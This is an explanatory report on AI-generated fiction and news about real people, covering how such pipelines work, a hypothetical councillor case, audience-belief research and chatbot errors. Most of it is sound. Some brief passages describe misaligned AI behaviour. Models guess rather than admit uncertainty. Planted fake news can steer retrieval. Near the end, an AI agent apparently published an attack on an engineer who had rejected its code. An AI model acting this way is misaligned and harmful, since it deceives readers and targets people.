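# AI-generated fiction about real people in the news

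## How live news becomes generated fiction

Live-news fiction is AI-generated fiction based on current news about identifiable real people. An AI system takes a recent event, such as a resignation or a cancelled television show, and turns it into a story, video, comic sketch or game in which real people do and say things they never did. A person is identifiable if some of the audience can recognise them, whether or not the work names them.

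Mara Ellison is an invented councillor in the invented town of Pellbrook. She is in the news only because auditors are reviewing a contract she signed, and nobody has accused her of anything. People in Pellbrook would take a fictional story about a local councillor with a contract under review to be about her, even if the story called her Maria Elliott.

AI-written news looks similar to generated fiction, but its publishers present it as true. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of channels that covered Russia's war in Ukraine with synthetic anchors, fabricated headlines and scripts from a language model. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* (2026) describes a company that published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, many with made-up credentials. Such an article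 can have the same sentences as a story and differ only in how the publisher presents it, and that presentation is easy to remove. Some material belongs to both categories. Lead Stories' *Beware Of Fake Fan Pages Spreading False Stories About Your Favorite Celebrities* (2025) describes "emotional fiction" that spammers produce with AI tools and disguise as local news.

A deepfake is a realistic imitation of a person's face, voice or body, and it doesn't need a plot. For example, somebody altered a real interview with the US congresswoman LaMonica McIver so that her lips matched another person's singing. Semafor distinguishes that kind of fakery from what it calls AI fanfiction, in which public figures act out made-up political dramas. A written story about Ellison with no picture or voice isn't a deepfake, but it can still depict her taking a bribe.

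Docudramas also give invented dialogue to real people, but human writers choose those lines, usually over months, and can be asked to explain their choices. Generated fiction can appear within an hour of the news, and it may contain a scene that no person chose or even read before publication.

### Models, prompts and retrieval

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, point out that nobody could vet that much text item by item, and that the model mostly composes new text resembling it rather than copying it. For people who appear often in the training data, such as Richard Nixon, the likely next words tend to be true. For people who appear rarely, as a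 town councillor probably would, the model relies on association. Lemley, for example, is a law professor who has written about trade secrets, and ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that a court had found him liable for misappropriating them. ChatGPT 4.0 did not repeat the claim. A false statement that a model produces when nobody has asked it to invent anything is called a hallucination. It reads just like a true statement, and may come with made-up quotations from reputable newspapers.

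A prompt is the text a model starts from, including instructions and any material supplied with them. Often the company running the service writes a standing part and the user types the rest. A user can ask for facts without putting any in the prompt. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), a study of how models treat their sources, used pairs of artificial news articles. The researchers told a model that it was an expert news editor, asked for a "factually sound" headline and paragraph, and gave it a one-line topic, such as a Macklemore concert in Chicago that ended early because of rain. They reran the prompt until they had two articles with different headlines and content. The prompt contained no report of any concert, so the model supplied everything beyond the topic line.

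Retrieval, which means fetching documents such as news articles and giving them to a model as it writes, supplies the information that prompt lacked. Without it, a model has only its training data, which stops at some date and may never have covered Pellbrook. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) uses a simple version to explain satirical articles from Australia and the United States. Australian satire often refers to local politicians or recent events that a model may not know about, so the model can request a DuckDuckGo search. Software runs the search and returns the top three results, and the model then identifies the real event behind the joke and explains the satire. Live-news fiction can use the same method, but starts with the event and generates the joke.

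A model that retrieves documents can still write things that are not in them. Henderson and colleagues describe "extractive" systems, which can only piece together passages from existing documents. These are safer for factual questions, but they cannot write a new scene, so anyone who wants fiction has to use a system that can make things up.

### From article to post

The first step is to fetch articles. Indicator's *This AI-generated podcast network publishes 11,000 episodes a day* describes how a Duke University student newspaper published a piece about a pole vaulter at 2:57 one afternoon. Seventeen minutes later, a podcast with no connection to the paper released an episode that repeated almost all the facts, often in the same order. The episode was AI-written news, but a fiction system could fetch its material just as fast, leaving little time for a correction or a second source. A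 system that reads only the top three search results can also miss things. If the auditors clear Ellison and that article ranks fourth, the story goes ahead without it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* argues that models also have hidden preferences among sources, and that these affect what they write. A fetched page may also be a joke or a fake, and it can look much like the rest once it is pasted into a prompt as plain text.

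The next step is choosing people and events, and fame matters a lot in that choice. Silverman (2025) reported in *Celebrity slop* that dozens of Facebook pages began publishing false stories about Stephen Colbert's plans and family after CBS announced the end of his late-night show. But the plot may exist before anyone has picked the person. In *Fact Check*, Duke (2026) examined posts claiming that each of a long list of celebrities had gone live at 3 a.m. to describe a threat. None had made such a statement; the spammers reused one scene and changed the name. Semafor found the same practice in a video about Representative Jasmine Crockett, whose story was adapted from one about Michelle Obama.

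Software was putting real people into fiction before today's language models. DATA Agent, a murder-mystery game generator that features in PROCJAM's *Real-world Data as a Seed*, took real people from open data and made some of them the culprits in murders they did not commit. Somebody like Ellison also faces a more mundane risk at this step, because a search for her surname can turn up two people.

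Requested invention is a made-up event that the user or producer asks for in the prompt. The prompt can also leave out facts. If a producer shortens the news to "councillor in contract probe", the prompt omits the fact that nobody has accused her. Vague requests are harder to classify. If a user asks for a gripping story about the Pellbrook audit and the model adds a bribe, the bribe counts as requested invention because the user asked for made-up events. But Ellison might fairly want to know who chose the bribe, since the user did not.

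The model mixes true and false details in the text it generates. One story described by Semafor sets the real attorney general, Pam Bondi, against an invented senator in the room where the Senate Judiciary Committee holds its hearings. Nothing in the story shows which details are real. AI images can add further mistakes. A flattering but false story about Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, cooking for disabled veterans circulated with an AI image in which his finger is stuck inside a levitating hamburger.

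Video takes little more effort than text. Lead Stories (2024) documented its own automated system, which makes a video in about a minute and combines each day's output into a short talk show with two robot presenters. Its videos are fact checks, but the same kind of system would work with a script about Ellison's arrest.

The next step is to add a title and a label, which can change whether the text reads as fiction or news. The same scene could be titled "The Envelope" or "Councillor Mara Ellison ARRESTED". A fiction disclaimer is a notice that a work or its events are invented. An accuracy warning is a notice that an AI system's factual answers may contain mistakes, which makes sense only where the user wanted facts. Even the right kind of notice may be of little use. Audible (2025) lists a satirical podcast, with AI-generated accents, whose disclaimer attributes any resemblance to real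 people to coincidence. One episode is called "Zelensky, Trump, and the Oval Office Oopsie", and the disclaimer doesn't help listeners tell which parts happened.

Some producers describe their videos as commentary or satire only when a journalist asks about them. *Hoe een Nederlands netwerk anoniem rijk wordt met AI-video's vol misleiding*, by Thomas, investigates Dutch producers who use AI and cheap international teams to make anonymous YouTube videos for profit. One of them had made videos about US election polls and advertised "shocking" final numbers in the title. He told Thomas that his work was political commentary and satire.

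The last step, publishing, may involve no editor. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) found more than 750 Facebook pages aimed at Belgian and Dutch audiences, with almost a million posts in two years. Many of the pages appear to belong to a Vietnamese company called BeeUp. Vermanen, Druijf and colleagues report in *Vietnamese nepnieuwsfabrieken verklaren 70 BN’ers onterecht dood op Facebook* that the company's head admitted his staff publish fake news and that nobody checks the posts. The network mixed fictional family tales and soap-opera gossip with false reports that living celebrities had died, so people who followed it for the family tales could get the death reports too. Others can copy a published post without its title or disclaimer, and the next system that searches for articles may fetch the copy.

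### The forms it takes

In a narrated video, a synthetic voice reads the story over pictures, so the audience doesn't have to read it. The YouTube channels that cast Crockett as a character use this format.

Interactive stories let the audience write part of the story. AI Dungeon, an early example, had more than a million monthly users by 2020. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) explains that the system writes the opening lines, the player types any action, and the system continues from there. Since a language model predicts each new passage from the text so far, whatever a player invents early on influences what follows. A bribe that a player mentions in the second turn can be an established fact in the story by the tenth. A more recent game, described in Y Combinator's *Pax Historia*, lets people play as a country while AI produces the other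 countries' responses. Creators build the game's maps and worlds. If a creator started from this morning's headlines and included real leaders, the game would become live-news fiction.

A chatbot that plays a person in the news works from a prompt containing the person's name, manner of speaking and perhaps some fetched articles. Each answer is an invented quotation. The Russian state news agency Sputnik offers something similar in its "Dugin Digital Edition", where an AI version of the philosopher Alexander Dugin lectures in English on the day's news, but the audience can't ask it questions.

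Satirical shows and sketches make up the remaining form. *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026) reports on a viral ad from the Los Angeles mayoral race that portrayed the candidate Spencer Pratt as Batman, with an AI-generated Marco Rubio cheering him on. Viewers know that Pratt is not Batman, but they could more easily mistake an invented endorsement for a real one.

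Public accounts of how these products turn current news into fiction are hard to find. *PolitUkladchik*, a weekly satirical show, does advertise its use of the news. It began in 2025 on Zvezda, a television channel owned by Russia's Ministry of Defense. The channel's announcement, which appears in the GDELT Project's *How AI-Powered Story Cataloging Stumbled Upon The "World's First Television Program"*, promised that the AI itself selects, analyses and comments on the main news of the week. The host is "Natasha", an avatar modelled on one of the channel's journalists. She opens one episode by telling viewers that a neural network created her and that her job is to collect the week's Western "political nonsense".

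The show also contains interviews that never took place. 404 Media's *Russian State TV Launches AI-Generated News Satire Show* describes one in which a fake Donald Trump proposes to end the war in Ukraine by building a casino in Moscow, and Worldcrunch describes another with an AI-generated Boris Johnson. It is much less clear how the week's news becomes these scenes. Zvezda's announcement covers the choice of topics but not the prompts or checks, and the GDELT Project, which found the show while cataloguing television news, could not establish how much of the selection AI does. Zvezda's claim about AI's role is an advertisement, and there is no particular reason to take it at face value. Zvezda also jokes in the announcement that its editors may disagree with the AI but usually don't, which lets the broadcaster enjoy the material while keeping a little distance from it.

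### One story, three causes

Now suppose that a story about Ellison appears online, and that it contains these two sentences:

> Mara Ellison had taken the money. By the time the auditors opened the file, the police were at her door.

She had taken no money, and no police came. There are at least three ways the sentences could have got there.

In version A, a user asked for a story in which Ellison takes a bribe, and the model wrote one. This is requested invention.

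In version B, the user wanted the week's council news retold as a short scene, with no new facts. The model hallucinated that Ellison had committed bribery, because it confused her with another person of the same surname who had been convicted of it.

In version C, the user made the same request as in B, and the model didn't mistake one person for another. But a fake local news site had reported that police had arrested Ellison for taking a bribe. The system fetched the page, and the model retold the story accurately. This is planted news, which is false material that somebody publishes so that automated systems will repeat it.

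The three versions use identical words and quite possibly do Ellison the same harm. Whether any of them is defamation (a false statement of fact about a person, communicated to others, that harms the person's reputation) is a separate question. Blame falls in different places. In A, the user chose the accusation and the service allowed it. In B, nobody chose it, so attention shifts to the companies that built the model and put it to this use. In C, whoever runs the fake site is responsible for the falsehood and may never have used the fiction system, but somebody also decided to let the system fetch from a site nobody had heard of.

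Each remedy also works for only some of the versions. Software that compares the finished story with the articles the system fetched should catch version B, provided the articles are about the right Ellison, because none of them mentions a bribe. It would pass version C, because the fake report supports every word. In version A, it would flag something the user already knows is false. A fiction disclaimer suits version A, where the bribe is invented and readers other than the user may not realise it. In versions B and C, the user asked for real events written as a scene, and would probably assume the disclaimer applied only to the dialogue and still believe the arrest happened.

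An investigator needs the prompt and the fetched pages to tell which version the two sentences came from, because the sentences alone don't show it. Someone who sees the story on Facebook has neither the prompt nor the pages. Even the prompt can be misleading, because a user who believes the fake arrest report might ask for a story about Ellison's bribe. The record would then look like version A, though the falsehood began as it did in version C.

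## Whether audiences take the fiction for fact

Someone who comes across the Ellison story on Facebook has to decide whether to believe it without knowing how it came about. Evidence on how people decide comes from news reporting and psychology experiments. Reporters have collected audience figures and comments from YouTube channels that publish such stories, but these don't measure belief. The experiments do, though most have used short stories, satire and deepfakes rather than this kind of fiction.

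### The story channels and their audiences

The YouTube channel "Mr. Noah's Stories" opened on 27 January 2025. By May, when Semafor reported on it, it had more than 42,000 subscribers and 5.6 million views. Its producers rewrote a story about Michelle Obama to be about Jasmine Crockett. The Crockett version was much more popular, so the name seems to have mattered more than the story. Crockett's explanation was "the algorithm loves my name". She got a few of the fakes removed and ignored the rest.

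These stories imitate the style of breaking news. A viewer who looked up the Senate hearing room in the Pam Bondi story would find that it exists, and might take that as evidence that the story is true.

Mother Jones found at least ten accounts producing invented stories about Trump administration figures and the Trump family. One of them, Elite Stories, passed 31 million views within months of its first video. Popularity varied widely, though. Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered Alternate Universe Where MAGA Figures Own Libs Is Thriving* describes a similar channel where one story about Barron Trump had over a million views and other uploads had a few hundred.

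The opponents in these stories often don't exist. *Videos Describe FAKE Courtroom Fight* (Lead Stories, 2025) reports that fact-checkers searched US government websites for a judge whom Bondi supposedly had arrested in his own courtroom, and found no federal judge of that name. The producers had used the same AI-generated face for a second invented judge, who shouted at Vice-President JD Vance. They seem to have requested these inventions because they wanted a courtroom fight.

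The same producers also make videos about real trials. Indicator identified 26 YouTube channels that used AI material and false claims to profit from the New York trial of the musician Sean "Diddy" Combs. Their roughly 900 videos about him drew nearly 70 million views in 12 months. One of the channels had previously covered public pensions in Pakistan, and its most popular video then had 18,000 views. After it switched to Combs, one video reached 113,000 views with a picture of Jay-Z beside a quotation he never gave. The Star's *AI videos push Combs trial misinformation, researchers say* (2025) appeared while the jury was still deliberating, but the figures don't show whether any juror had seen the videos.

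Indicator also found 24 channels, with over 1.7 billion combined views, that mainly post AI-generated court, legal or police bodycam scenes. Many of those scenes seem to involve invented defendants and officers, so most of the total probably isn't for fiction about real people in the news. Some videos in the genre do show real people. Deepfakes of Jack Smith, the former special counsel who prosecuted Donald Trump, got more than a million views on two channels, a small number compared with 1.7 billion.

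*YouTube channels spreading fake, anti-Labour videos viewed 1.2bn times in 2025* (2025), a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, covers more than 150 channels whose output included fake accusations about Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister. The 1.2 billion views include both ordinary hostile commentary and made-up events, and nobody has published a figure for the made-up events alone.

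### What a view or a comment can show

A video's view count can include people who didn't believe it or didn't watch it to the end, and Semafor suspected that bots made up part of the audience for these stories. The count is therefore only an upper limit on how many people a false story could have misled.

Comments look more informative. Under the Barron Trump story, Gizmodo found viewers praising his manners and upbringing, and one of the top comments was "His parents must be proud!" That strongly suggests belief, although a fan who knew the story was fiction could write the same thing while playing along. Mother Jones quotes another commenter who looked into some stories about Keanu Reeves, discovered that they were made up, and now watches such videos "just for entertainment". An approving comment from that viewer might look the same as one from a believer.

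Commenters are also a small and unusual part of the audience. *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, 2026) describes one misleading video about a bank leaving California that had nearly 300,000 views and 1,300 comments, or about one comment for every 230 views. Tani wrote that commenters on another such channel didn't seem "to realize or care" that AI had assembled the videos, but the comments don't show whether they hadn't realized or didn't care.

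Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, told Fortune (2026) that opponents of US immigration enforcement might watch fabricated confrontations with officers as "fan fiction" or wishful thinking. But his informed guess was that most viewers can't tell the videos are fake.

In a YouGov poll for the fact-checking charity Full Fact, only 3% of people said they found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated (Gulf Today, 2026). The poll measured people's confidence in identifying AI-generated videos, not whether they believed the content. A viewer can recognise a synthetic voice immediately and still assume that the news is real.

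### When the story flatters its subject

Semafor found that these stories tend to flatter their subjects and had not yet caused politicians real political problems. Politicians were spending more time dealing with bogus estimates of their net worth. It is reasonable to ask what harm a false story does if it only makes someone look brave or kind.

A flattering story usually needs a loser, who may also be real. In one invented story about Crockett, she gets two sitting Supreme Court justices arrested, which never happened. The story compliments her, but it also accuses two identifiable people. Schenk, in *Whoopi Goldberg Did NOT Collapse In Court*, examined a video in which the White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt wins an enormous lawsuit against the television host Whoopi Goldberg. There was no such lawsuit. Leavitt might find the video flattering, but Goldberg probably would not.

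Even when the losing character is invented, a story can still somewhat harm the reputation of the group that character represents. One viewer of a story in which Barron Trump defeats a fictional professor wrote that their opinion of professors had "lowered again".

Fiction that flatters a politician can also harm voters. If the Pellbrook story had shown Ellison exposing a corrupt contractor at a public meeting, residents who believed it might vote for her because of something she never did. She would have little reason to complain, so the story might stay online longer than an attack on her would. The real contractor, who is probably also identifiable in a town that size, would have good reason to complain.

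### Believing that it happened

A story can mislead a reader in more than one way. A Pellbrook resident who reads that police came to Ellison's door might believe it happened. Or she might know the story is fiction, but months later remember something about Ellison and the police and forget where she read it. Or she might never believe the story and still trust Ellison a bit less. Researchers have studied all three effects, usually separately.

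The closest large survey on whether people believe such fiction concerns satire. For six months in 2019, communication researchers Garrett, Bond and Poulsen picked ten of the most shared false political stories every two weeks and asked a representative group of more than 800 Americans whether claims based on them were true. The 120 falsehoods came from fake news reports and satirical sites. The researchers' account appears in *Too many people think satirical news is real*, published by Ohio State News.

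For eight of the 23 claims that began on The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site, at least 15% of Republicans called the claim "definitely true". Democrats were more often fooled by The Onion, which supplied nine claims. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, then a White House counsellor, had made a remark that The Onion invented. People seem more likely to believe an invented quotation when it fits what they already think of the speaker or the other party.

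The survey measured how many people believed a false claim, not how many readers mistook a satirical article for fact. The researchers showed respondents the claims without the articles, so someone who answered "definitely true" may never have seen the satire. Some may have heard the claim from a friend, and others may just have found it plausible.

For each of the other 15 Babylon Bee claims, fewer than 15% of Republicans were sure it was true, even though the researchers had chosen claims from the most widely shared falsehoods of the moment. Still, if 2,000 Pellbrook residents read the story and 15% took it as fact, 300 of Ellison's neighbours would think police had arrested her.

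It's unclear which way the result would shift for live-news fiction. Readers who notice a joke in a satirical article have a reason to doubt the rest, but the courtroom dramas on YouTube are mostly earnest, so viewers usually don't get that cue. On the other hand, people who have watched many of these videos may realize they are fiction because the press secretary wins arguments more often than a real one would.

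### Remembering the story but not the label

People often pick up facts from fiction, and many of these are correct because novelists do research. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, ran three experiments on what happens when stories get facts wrong. Participants read short stories containing information about the real world and, after a short delay, answered questions. They relied on the stories even where these contradicted fairly well-known facts. Shortly after reading, they could usually say which information had come from a story, but after a week they were less accurate. Marsh, Balota and Roediger, in *Learning facts from fiction*, later found that healthy older adults also pick up errors from stories.

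In Marsh and Fazio's *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warning students about errors in the stories did not reduce their reliance on those errors. Rewriting some of the stories at a sixth-grade reading level instead of a twelfth-grade one, in case readers needed spare attention to notice mistakes, did not help either. Making readers check for errors after every sentence reduced the effect but did not remove it, and few people read stories on Facebook that carefully. According to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the work, readers later repeated 5% of the errors they had spotted themselves.

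Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, examined what happens after a longer gap. They recruited 81 people at the University of Cologne, 58 of whom read a 19-page story about a kidnapped student. Its characters made 16 general claims in passing, for example about whether exercise strengthens the heart. Half of the claims were true and half false, and a second version of the story reversed which were true. The other 23 people read an unrelated story as a comparison group. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the same topics on a nine-point scale, some immediately and others about two weeks later.

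Immediately after reading, people who had read a false assertion agreed with the truth 0.34 points less than the comparison group. After two weeks the gap was 0.61 points. True assertions made no significant difference at either time. Partial eta squared for the difference between true and false assertions, which is roughly the share of variation that this factor explains once the others are set aside, rose from 0.07 to 0.28. Readers were less certain at first where the story contradicted what they knew, but two weeks later their certainty was back near the comparison group's level.

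Psychologists call this growth in persuasion over time a sleeper effect. Appel and Richter's explanation is that readers discount a claim because it came from a story, then forget the source faster than the claim. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. They also measured one group immediately and a different group after two weeks, with about 29 people in each, so the evidence for growth is a comparison of two small groups. The immediate effect has much more research behind it. In *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, Oschatz and Marker write that stories are often more persuasive than other kinds of messages just after people read or see them.

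A bigger difference between these experiments and Ellison is how central the claim is to the story. Readers have no stake in a passing remark about exercise and little reason to stop reading to question it, whereas an accusation against a councillor is the plot itself. Readers might therefore be more likely to check the accusation, or they might remember it better. The experiments tested general knowledge, so they can't show which.

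An AI label can disappear within days as a video is reposted online. PolitiFact traced a video of Barron Trump singing on "America's Got Talent", which he had not done. A YouTube version posted on 8 February clearly identified the video as AI-made. The next day it was on TikTok with "Ai" in the caption, and by 12 February somebody had posted it on Facebook as a real performance. Tani reports a more prominent case from January 2026, when President Trump reposted two clips from an AI-heavy YouTube channel with the false news that Walmart was closing hundreds of Californian stores. Reposting a clip doesn't prove that the person believed it, but it does show the clip to people who hadn't chosen to watch the channel.

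### Knowing it is fake and still judging the person

The experiments closest to the Ellison story are in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026). Americans watched a one-minute video in which "John Carter", an invented local government official, seems to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Some participants saw a deepfake, some saw an actor in an unaltered recording, and a control group saw the recording with slot-machine noise over the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with zero labelled "impossible to say". Someone who knows that the confession is fake has learned nothing from it about Carter's guilt, and ought to answer near zero.

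In the first experiment, with 175 people, those who had received a warning that the video was a deepfake averaged 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. The standardised difference, Cohen's *d*, was 0.96, which means the averages were almost one standard deviation apart. The second experiment, with 275 people, compared several versions:

| Video and warning | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Control, confession inaudible | −0.29 |
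| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, warning that this video is one | 0.62 |
| Genuine video, no warning | 2.18 |
| Genuine video, general warning | 1.49 |
| Genuine video, false warning that it is a deepfake | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed about three-fifths of the deepfake's effect, leaving the warned group 0.60 standard deviations above the control group. Even participants who said they believed the warning tended to rely on the confession. The general warning also lowered ratings for the genuine video, so part of its effect is indiscriminate distrust.

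A third experiment, with 223 people in the UK, replaced the bribe with something milder, a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Viewers of the deepfake who had been warned averaged 1.04, compared with 2.00 for people who saw the real actor without a warning. This experiment had no control video, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 1.04 came from the confession.

The main difficulty with all three is that Carter and the influencer don't exist. A reader who says that Raskolnikov, the student in *Crime and Punishment*, is guilty of murder isn't mistaking the novel for fact. Participants may likewise have been answering about the story, treating the confession as part of a puzzle they were meant to solve. Clark and Lewandowsky call this structure "nested fiction" and accept that it could explain some of the result.

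*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a much larger sample, found the same pattern but has the same problem. In the study, 1,250 people in the UK read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness who names a local politician, also invented, as the driver. The politician never appears in the video, which makes it closer to a written accusation than a fake confession is. Participants described what had happened in their own words before giving any ratings, and the researchers combined the descriptions and ratings into a guilt score.

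The warning reduced the score substantially (partial eta squared = 0.126), but people who received it still scored higher than people who saw no video. Some remaining suspicion may be reasonable, since they were told only that the content was "likely to be false". The researchers had also expected a foreign accent to make the witness less credible, but it made the witness slightly more credible.

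Experiments with real politicians avoid the worry about invented characters. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine speech or a manipulated one. The manipulated videos falsely showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters and Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, giving an extremist speech.

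Viewers mostly recognized the videos as fake and rated them much less believable than the real speeches. Their opinions of the politicians still fell, especially among people who had liked them. Fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the videos but did not restore their opinions of the politicians. Among American participants, a second viewing lowered opinions further without making the claims more believable. By the end of the week, opinions had mostly recovered.

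That last result seems to conflict with Appel and Richter's, where the effect grew over two weeks. But the Pelosi study measured opinions of a person, while Appel and Richter measured agreement with factual claims, so both could be right. A resident of Pellbrook might stop feeling cross with Ellison and still vaguely remember something about the police. Pelosi also had decades of coverage to pull people's opinions back to where they had been, while Ellison has one article about an audit, so damage to her might well last longer. That is a guess, but it would be worth testing.

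Most of this evidence comes from video, and much live-news fiction is text, but the difference may matter less than it seems. Gillian Murphy, who led a study of deepfakes and false memories, did not think her results pointed to a "uniquely powerful threat" compared with older kinds of misinformation, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*. Her view is reassuring about deepfakes, but it also suggests that short stories could carry a similar risk.

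### Evidence that labels work

Some labels clearly have an effect. Clark and Lewandowsky's specific warning, a single sentence on a screen, removed more than half of the deepfake's effect. Garrett and his colleagues compared ways of flagging inaccurate posts and found the label "satire" to be "uniquely effective". People who saw it were less likely to believe or share the story and thought less of its source.

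An AI label had no such effect in an experiment that PsyPost covers. The researchers labelled political messages with their supposed authorship, and 92% of participants said they believed the label, but it did not change how persuasive the messages were. This is broadly consistent with the satire result, because a satire label means that the events didn't happen, while an AI label only identifies the writer, and an argument for a policy is no weaker because a machine wrote it. A reader who sees an AI label on a story about Ellison still can't tell from the label whether the account of her arrest is accurate.

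Experiments probably show labels at their best, because disclaimers on published videos can be brief, vague or missing. Spearing and colleagues kept their warning on screen for at least five seconds, while the story channel that Gizmodo looked at showed its fiction disclaimer for about one second, before videos that could run for half an hour. The channel behind one of the Bondi stories described all its content as "purely fictional", but the channel with the Goldberg lawsuit stated only that its videos "do not claim absolute truth", which could also apply to a documentary. Indicator found some court videos with YouTube's label for altered or synthetic content, some with no label, and some wrongly labelled "Auto-dubbed".

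### How often harm follows

False beliefs don't always have consequences. According to *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, much of the writing on deepfakes speculates about how they could affect elections or courts. Tani thinks the fears about deepfakes before the 2024 US election turned out to be largely overblown, but that the problem is now becoming more serious.

For Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, Full Fact and the University of Westminster assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, including videos, audio, images and false statements from chatbots. Using a harm-risk model from an earlier four-year project, they judged that 94 of the items, or 84%, gave people a substantially false or misleading understanding. But only 46, or 41%, had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific consequences such as violence,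 fraud or damage to health.

Misleading items are therefore often not harmful, even among those that fact-checkers thought worth collecting. The researchers rated potential harm, so the 46 items are not proven cases of it. The collection is also a snapshot rather than a random sample, so the 41% figure is not an estimate for AI-made falsehoods in general. Volume matters too, since AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks, according to the charity's *What’s the harm?* (2026).

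The model covers harm to society better than harm to an individual like Ellison. In 39 of the outcomes the researchers identified, a large part or all of the public was at risk. In only one could a specific individual have faced abuse serious enough to affect their health or behaviour. The model's eight kinds of harm include unrest, scams and changes in political attitudes, but not damage to one person's reputation. If the story about Ellison led people to threaten her, that would count as abuse, and if it cost her the next election, that might count as a change in political attitudes. If her neighbours just stopped talking to her, that probably wouldn't count as any of the eight.

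## Errors nobody asked for: hallucination and AI-written news

In version B of the Ellison story, the user wanted the week's council news as a short scene, but the model invented a bribe and an arrest. Fetching accurate articles and putting them in the prompt makes this kind of error less likely, but the model can still make mistakes about the people in them.

The best evidence comes from AI assistants that answer questions about the news, which is much the same work a live-news fiction system does before it starts writing fiction. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists check answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The EBU's companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the mistakes by type.

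### The wrong person

Jeffery Battle, a technology expert known as the "Aerospace Professor", discovered that a search for his name on Microsoft's Bing produced a short summary that mixed his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* explains that Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after 9/11. He was convicted of seditious conspiracy, and the summary falsely attributed that conviction to the professor. The professor and his company sued on 7 July 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023). The professor sought money and the removal of the false information from Bing "in perpetuity". Microsoft had not responded to the complaint when Knowing Machines described the case.

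The conviction and the professor's career were both real, but they belonged to two different men. Software that checked each claim in the summary against Bing's sources might have found support for all of them and missed the mix-up. Version B of the Ellison story has the same cause.

Chatbots can also confuse people who have different names. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economic affairs minister, called her country's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the remark to President Zelensky, although the article it cited named the right speaker. The only reason may be that Zelensky's name appears beside statements about Ukraine far more often than Svyrydenko's does.

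### Likely details

News articles have gaps, usually because the reporter doesn't know the missing facts. A BBC journalist who assessed one of Gemini's answers complained that it "tries to fill the gap with explanation" when it should have made clear that nobody knew.

AI systems can easily add causes that the evidence doesn't support. Copilot implied that Elon Musk resigned as an adviser to President Trump because of the argument over whether a gesture of his was a Nazi salute. The EBU's evaluators found no evidence for that link. Stories rely on causal links even more than news summaries do. If Ellison missed a council meeting in the week the audit opened, the obvious scene would show her hiding from the auditors, even though she might have been absent because of a cold.

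OpenAI research cited by the EBU suggests that AI assistants guess because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as an exam does when a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. In the EBU study, the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

The added detail can even be a real person. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes how a clickbait website quoted Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, on whether an AI-generated Hagrid might replace the late actor Robbie Coltrane in future Harry Potter films. Binns couldn't recall speaking to the site or hearing of it. The article also called him a professor at Cambridge, which is wrong but plausible. Binns and Edwards assume that a language model wrote the quotation, though they can't prove it. If they are right, a model writing a fictional scene about the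 Pellbrook audit could also add a real accountant or police officer whom neither the user nor the fetched articles had mentioned.

### Quotations that nobody gave

Fake quotations are common enough that the EBU measured them separately. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy. The figure was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least.

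Some of these quotations seem to be entirely invented, but others begin as paraphrases. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", when she had said "savage pay cuts". The change keeps her meaning and would be acceptable in a summary, but readers expect words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own.

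Two newsrooms made this mistake in 2026. In February, Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered an AI agent that had apparently published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected its code. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog post about the incident, but Shambaugh wrote that they "never existed", according to Techdirt.

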